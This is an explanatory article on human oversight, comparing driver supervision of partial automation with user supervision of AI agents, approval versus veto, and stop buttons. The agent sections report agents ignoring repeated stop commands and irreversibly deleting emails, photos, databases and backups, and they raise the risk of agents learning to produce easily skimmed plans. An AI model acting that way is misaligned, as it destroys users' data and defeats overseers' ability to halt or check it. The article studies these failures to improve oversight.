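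Tesla had already recalled about 2 million vehicles in 2023, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards against driver inattention. The best measurements of Tesla's driver monitoring predate the recall, so they can't show whether it worked. The cars that Mueller and colleagues studied had software from 2021 and 2022, and IIHS tested a version from earlier in 2023.

The 17 videos from this year suggest that the recall hasn't solved the problem, although it may have reduced it. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare how often drivers looked away or crashed per mile before and after the update. Tesla is best placed to do this, since its cars send it crash data automatically.

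### From approval to veto

Regulation 171 also governs who decides that the car should change lane, overtake or turn. It recognises three kinds of manoeuvre, which differ in what happens if the driver does nothing:

- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver commands the car to act without the system having suggested it. Without a command, the car stays in its lane.
- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes the action and the driver has to agree. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must not go ahead.
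- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system gives notice and then acts. If the driver doesn't respond, the car goes ahead.

The change from confirming to merely being notified is the step from approval to veto that Baum and Laux consider a change in kind.

Regulators made this change in stages. The original regulation mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section on them blank, and UNECE later removed the references so that nobody would read them as permission. A first set of amendments allowed such manoeuvres and let cars omit the request for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024). The amendments took effect on 26 September 2025 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2025).

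A second set of amendments goes further by allowing a car to start an overtaking manoeuvre by itself, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on other roads, including city streets (ETSC, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Countries adopted these amendments in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

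Under the original text, the car was to inform the driver at least three seconds ahead "where possible". A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react then has 1.5 left to check the mirrors and decide whether to use the veto. This may be enough if the driver already knows what is in the next lane, but probably not otherwise.

The driver also has to veto manoeuvres that would be illegal. System-initiated manoeuvres are supposed to follow national traffic rules, but UNECE accepts that this may not be fully achievable and says the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations involving Full Self-Driving, which changes lanes without the driver's input.

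Requiring the driver's approval is safer than allowing a veto only if drivers who aren't paying attention fail to approve. Suppose a system proposes a dangerous lane change once in 1,000 times, and the driver isn't looking on one occasion in 20. With a veto, the car makes a dangerous lane change without objection once in 20,000 times. If the car needs approval and the distracted driver doesn't respond, it makes none of these lane changes. But if drivers have got used to pressing the button without looking, approval works no better than a veto. Nobody seems to have measured whether distracted drivers more often fail to respond or approve without looking, and the case for requiring approval largely depends on this.

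IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes a survey in which drivers overwhelmingly preferred starting lane changes themselves to having the car start them. IIHS's ratings require the driver to start or confirm every lane change.

ETSC, a European road safety group, opposes the amendments. It argues that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that looking towards the road doesn't mean being ready to act. Its expert Frank Mütze says that having a driver watch for long periods and then intervene in a split second is "a recipe for disaster". In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, he argues for banning both features in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe.

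Mütze's argument about attention is stronger than his argument about hands. Given Volvo's results, letting go of the wheel may do little harm. But if drivers can look at an obstacle and still wait for the car to deal with it, checking where they look is a weak basis for letting the car start an overtaking manoeuvre.

The regulators had little evidence either way. When a UNECE working party discussed the second set of amendments in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anything showed that the earlier rules had been safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each stage added new uses and wasn't meant to fix safety problems in earlier ones. This didn't answer China's question. The chair of the working party said it would welcome safety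 data.

Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in the second set of amendments, but worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assisted driving too close to full automation. The amendments also require manufacturers to report safety-critical incidents to the authorities, who may therefore get evidence about the features' safety after the features are on the road.

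In some other ways, the UN rules protect the driver's control better than China's forthcoming standard. If a driver brakes harder than the system, Regulation 171 forbids the system to control the speed again until the driver reactivates it. The Chinese standard makes an exception for light braking.

### Backstops, narrower limits and cars that need no supervisor

Better monitoring is only one way to make up for inattentive drivers. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which depends on factors such as whether a human can override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine to perform. Monitoring is meant to restore direct control, while the alternatives rely more on the car.

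Automatic emergency braking has the strongest evidence of these. IIHS research found that it prevents as many as half of all front-to-rear crashes, according to Carrier Management. Regulation 171 requires every Level 2 car to have it and forbids the driver-assistance system from suppressing it. Emergency braking doesn't depend on the driver looking up, so it can still help in the last two seconds, when a warning would come too late.

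But emergency braking is weakest at the speeds where people most use partial automation. IIHS's newer test uses 50, 60 and 70 km/h, and more than 77 per cent of the 2026 models it had tested by its 2026 awards did acceptably or well. At 120 km/h, the speed of the car in the San Antonio crash, a car needs nearly three times as much distance to stop as it does at 70 km/h. Ford's emergency braking did nothing in that crash. Making such systems more sensitive would also make them brake more often when there is no hazard.

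A manufacturer could instead limit where and how fast the automation works. NTSB wants federal guidelines under which a system's top speed depends on what it can do. For stationary vehicles, a reasonable limit would be the speed from which ACC can stop within the distance at which its sensors reliably recognise them:

maximum speed = √(2 × ACC's hardest braking × recognition distance)

If ACC can brake at 3.5 m/s² and its sensors reliably recognise a stopped car at 100 metres, the limit is about 26 m/s, or 95 km/h. If they recognise it only at 60 metres, the limit falls to 74 km/h. These figures are slightly too high because they ignore the delay before the brakes respond. Many buyers would find such a car disappointing on a motorway. They could still drive faster with the automation off, and would lose convenience rather than safety, since partial automation hasn't been shown to prevent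 crashes.

Koopman argues that the car should enforce such limits itself, because drivers can't. A manual may tell them not to use the system in fog, but few people could say when haze becomes fog, or how worn a lane marking has to be before a camera can no longer detect it. If the car detects that it has left the conditions it can handle, it should warn the driver and switch off in an orderly way. Regulation 171 requires something similar for limits that the system can detect. For limits that it can't detect, the manufacturer has to convince the approval authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe.

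Koopman also thinks an obvious limit is better than one that drivers rarely encounter. A car that stops for most red lights may be more dangerous than one that stops for none, because its driver forgets about the lights instead of quickly learning to handle every one. The same could be true of stopped vehicles on a motorway. But a system that missed very few of them could still be safer overall, even with complacent drivers.

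Carmakers could combine monitoring with these limits. Koopman suggests that a car which detects inattention should sound an alert and also drive more cautiously until the driver is watching again. For example, it might increase its following distance after two seconds of inattention, long before an alarm would be reasonable. The extra distance would help if traffic ahead braked suddenly, but not if the sensors missed a stopped car.

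Regulation 171's introduction states that only a fully automated system may let the driver stop paying attention, because only such a system can handle everything it is likely to meet within its operating conditions. In June 2026, UNECE's members adopted the first global rules for these systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must document a safety case showing that the car can do the whole driving task safely. The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility shouldn't fall on the user while an automated system is driving.

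Removing the supervisor can work if the car is designed to drive without one. Waymo's driverless cars are designed this way, and IIHS reported in July 2026 that their crash rates were 68 per cent lower than those of human drivers. An ordinary car with ACC and lane centring would not become safer if its driver were allowed to sleep.

In many US states, the laws on automated vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the driver as a supervisor in name only, because they can avoid those laws by declaring that a human is responsible for watching the car. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole" and would close it by regulating the most capable Level 2 cars as automated vehicles, whatever their makers call them.

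## Does the same reasoning apply to AI agents that act without asking?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on the kind of language model behind chatbots, that takes actions for its user, such as editing files or sending messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to remove the duplicates from a folder of 3,000 family photographs and then email a relative that the folder is ready.

On one setting, the agent shows each command before running it and waits for the user to click "approve". On another, it starts work at once, displays its progress and continues until it finishes or the user presses "stop".

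This is the difference between approval and veto, which Baum and Laux consider a change in kind. If the user leaves the room to make tea, an agent that asks will wait, while one that doesn't ask will carry on, as ACC does. The user is in the loop for the first agent's steps and on the loop for the second's. Many agents mix the two, for example by reading files freely but asking before they delete any, so whether the user is in or on the loop again depends on the decision.

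### The photographs and the four conditions

Suppose the agent mistakes edited copies for duplicates and starts deleting the wrong photographs at 100 a second. The user's ability to supervise it effectively depends on the same four conditions as a driver's.

A user's causal power depends on whether the stop button works and whether deleted files can be recovered. A user who stops the agent after ten seconds loses 1,000 photographs if deletion is permanent, and none if the files went to a recycle bin. But the button may fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, a director at Meta saw an agent deleting the emails in her inbox and used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop. It kept going until she got to her computer and shut it down, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

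To have epistemic access, the user needs to know which files the agent is deleting. The message "removing duplicates" doesn't show whether the files are actually duplicates. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

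Self-control is easy for thirty seconds but much harder during a three-hour job or at the sixtieth request for approval. A user in a hurry may also lack fitting intentions, because they would rather finish than check the agent's work.

An agent that asks first gives the user causal power over every step, since no step can happen without their approval. Asking doesn't guarantee the other three conditions, though. For example, a user learns very little about what is in a folder called "old_copies" from a request to delete it.

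### What people catch when an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

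That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

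Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also tested the same commands on an automated check, which reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. It blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed. Requiring both the testers' approval and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

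Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in August 2026. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. On the other hand, every tester got a dangerous command, while most real sessions probably contain none, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who reviews one such change a week may well do better than a tester on the fiftieth request, but the experiment didn't test that.

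Users seem to consider bigger decisions more carefully. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of these users may have changed their minds, but plans are also easier to judge than commands, and there are far fewer of them. An agent that asks less often, about larger decisions, might therefore get more supervision from the same person.

People who carefully review the code an agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67 per cent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose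 a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more freely. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures could be higher.

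*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to agents. It claims that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use agents for long periods lose the skill and critical judgement they need to supervise them. It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim.

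The position paper draws on other people's studies of several kinds of AI. Anthropic's experiment supports its claim about fatigue, because the testers got worse within a single session. The experiment doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, which would require following the same people for months.

### From approving to watching

Experienced users often stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. Anthropic studied this in early 2026, using records of how people worked with Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures:

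| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

The first row compares users with fewer than 50 sessions to users with about 750. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

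The increase in interruptions is encouraging, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. They may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. People who found agents hard to supervise may also have given up long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's own text, adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may have switched it off only because they had never liked it.

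Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This could mean that the agent had improved, that the staff were paying less attention, or both. To find out, Anthropic would need to know how many errors the agent made.

Claude Code can also stop and ask when it is unsure. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, on harder tasks, it does this more often than people interrupt it. This takes some of the burden off the user, but an agent has no reason to ask about a problem it doesn't recognise, such as when it mistakes edited photographs for duplicates.

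### Undoing, pausing and noticing

Agents and cars both leave their supervisors to deal with rare failures after long periods of routine success, sometimes with very little time to react. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the agent was working largely by itself. They collected only public incidents, so their data can't show how common such failures are. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

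Suppose a user glances at the screen every 30 seconds. The chance that a glance falls within those nine seconds is 30 per cent. If the user then needs three seconds to understand what is happening and press stop, the chance of stopping the deletion before it finishes falls to 20 per cent, and much of the data may already be gone.

The comparison with cars doesn't apply when an agent's action can be undone. Nobody can undo a crash, but a deleted file may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days. The user then has a month to intervene instead of nine seconds, and doesn't need to watch the deletion. An email program can similarly hold each message for ten minutes before sending it.

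Designers have to arrange this before the agent starts work. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Google that was supposed to clear one project's temporary files and instead deleted everything on a drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Most attempts at recovery failed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the law's usual remedies, such as emergency stops and rollbacks, may not work for agents that take irreversible actions.

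Agents can also usually pause. If the automated check in Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval, and the user, unlike a driver, doesn't have to answer immediately. Many designers take advantage of this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68 per cent of which run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes.

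Some agents can't pause so easily, because their actions have effects that continue after the agent stops. At an Australian telecoms company, an agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Halting the agent wouldn't have recalled the technicians already on the road.

An agent's errors can be much harder to notice than a car's. A driver can see a lorry that ACC has missed, but an agent's user often has only the agent's own report and a result that looks finished.

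*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who used a coding agent to write short programs. Some programs contained a planted error that the supplied tests didn't catch. One was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero.

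The participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. They had been warned that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking of their own. But many just ran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its work. In five cases, they produced output that revealed the error without realising what it meant. When they missed an error, they were highly confident in the program 79 per cent of the time.

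A visible failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had gone obviously wrong, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the hidden error. The second result comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it fits what happened on Volvo's test track after half an hour of faultless driving.

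The tasks were artificial, and the share of errors participants fixed depended heavily on how hard the errors were to spot. They fixed 75 per cent in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. A single detection rate for people supervising agents would therefore mean little without a description of the errors.

### What European law asks for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or reverse what the system does. These requirements cover much of causal power and epistemic access, and some of self-control. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision.

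These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from a law firm, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

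An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall into the first group, while one that tidies its owner's photographs probably wouldn't be high-risk at all. UN Regulation 171 is more directly relevant to a driver using ACC with lane centring.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including explicit consent. If an agent rejects someone's loan application by itself, the decision is solely automated. But if a bank clerk has to approve each rejection and approves all of them without reading any, the applicant is no better off, even though there is now a human in the loop.

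The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls arrangements like this "quasi-automation". It concludes that if people accept a system's output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The supervisor doesn't offer this as an interpretation of the law, so the conclusion doesn't settle how carefully the clerk would have to read for the decision to fall outside Article 22.

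"There is no automated decision-making if a human supervises" is one of twelve assumptions that the report considers mistaken or unsafe. The others are:

- About the system: that it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a human in unusual cases.
- About people and systems together: that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that operators have the authority to overrule it and the means to do so, that a human and a machine work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system.
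- About the operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

Most of these assumptions would be familiar to anyone who has investigated a crash involving partial automation, and two of the report's examples are fatal crashes, of a Tesla in 2016 and the Uber test car in 2018. The assumption about authority matters more in offices than in cars, since nobody forbids drivers to brake. In Poland, advisers at job centres could officially overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so. An employee supervising a company's AI agent could similarly have a stop button but a manager who doesn't want it used.

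### Is a working stop button enough?

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced AI models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Next Web, he thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

There is a good case for putting a stop control first, because it works against errors that nobody predicted and engineers can test it before anyone relies on it. It is also less common than one might expect. Wang and colleagues count 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human failed. In the inbox case, the director had noticed the problem and wanted to stop it, and she lacked only a working stop button.

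But a stop button does nothing until someone presses it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a stop button provides only the last of these. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a human in the loop isn't a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the damage. For a harmful action that the user has to interrupt, the relationship is roughly:

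share of harm prevented = share noticed in time × share of stops that work

Suppose a user notices one harmful action in seven, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. If the stop button works nine times out of ten, the user prevents about 13 per cent of the harm. A perfect button raises this to 14 per cent. Keeping the original button but doubling the share of harmful actions the user notices raises it to 26 per cent.

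The comparison with an insider supports the same conclusion. A company that could suspend a dishonest accountant at any moment, but never looked at the accounts, would have little control over the accountant. Companies also limit what insiders can do, and an agent without permission to delete the backups can't delete them, however quickly it acts and whether or not anyone is watching.

Anyone who relies on human supervision of an agent can measure how well it works by planting errors, as Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this routinely and giving people a break or more training when they miss too many. Planting errors is much easier with agents than with cars. Anthropic only had to change the text of a request, while Volvo needed a test track and a balloon car, and it would be irresponsible to switch off an unsuspecting driver's ACC on a motorway.

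Planted errors have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues accept that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. People might also get good at spotting planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

However, the results could help the overseers themselves. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference, even after the researchers improved the software they used. Halfway through Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw which of their programs had failed. They fixed 28 per cent of the hidden errors before that and 51 per cent afterwards, although some of the improvement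 may have come from practice.
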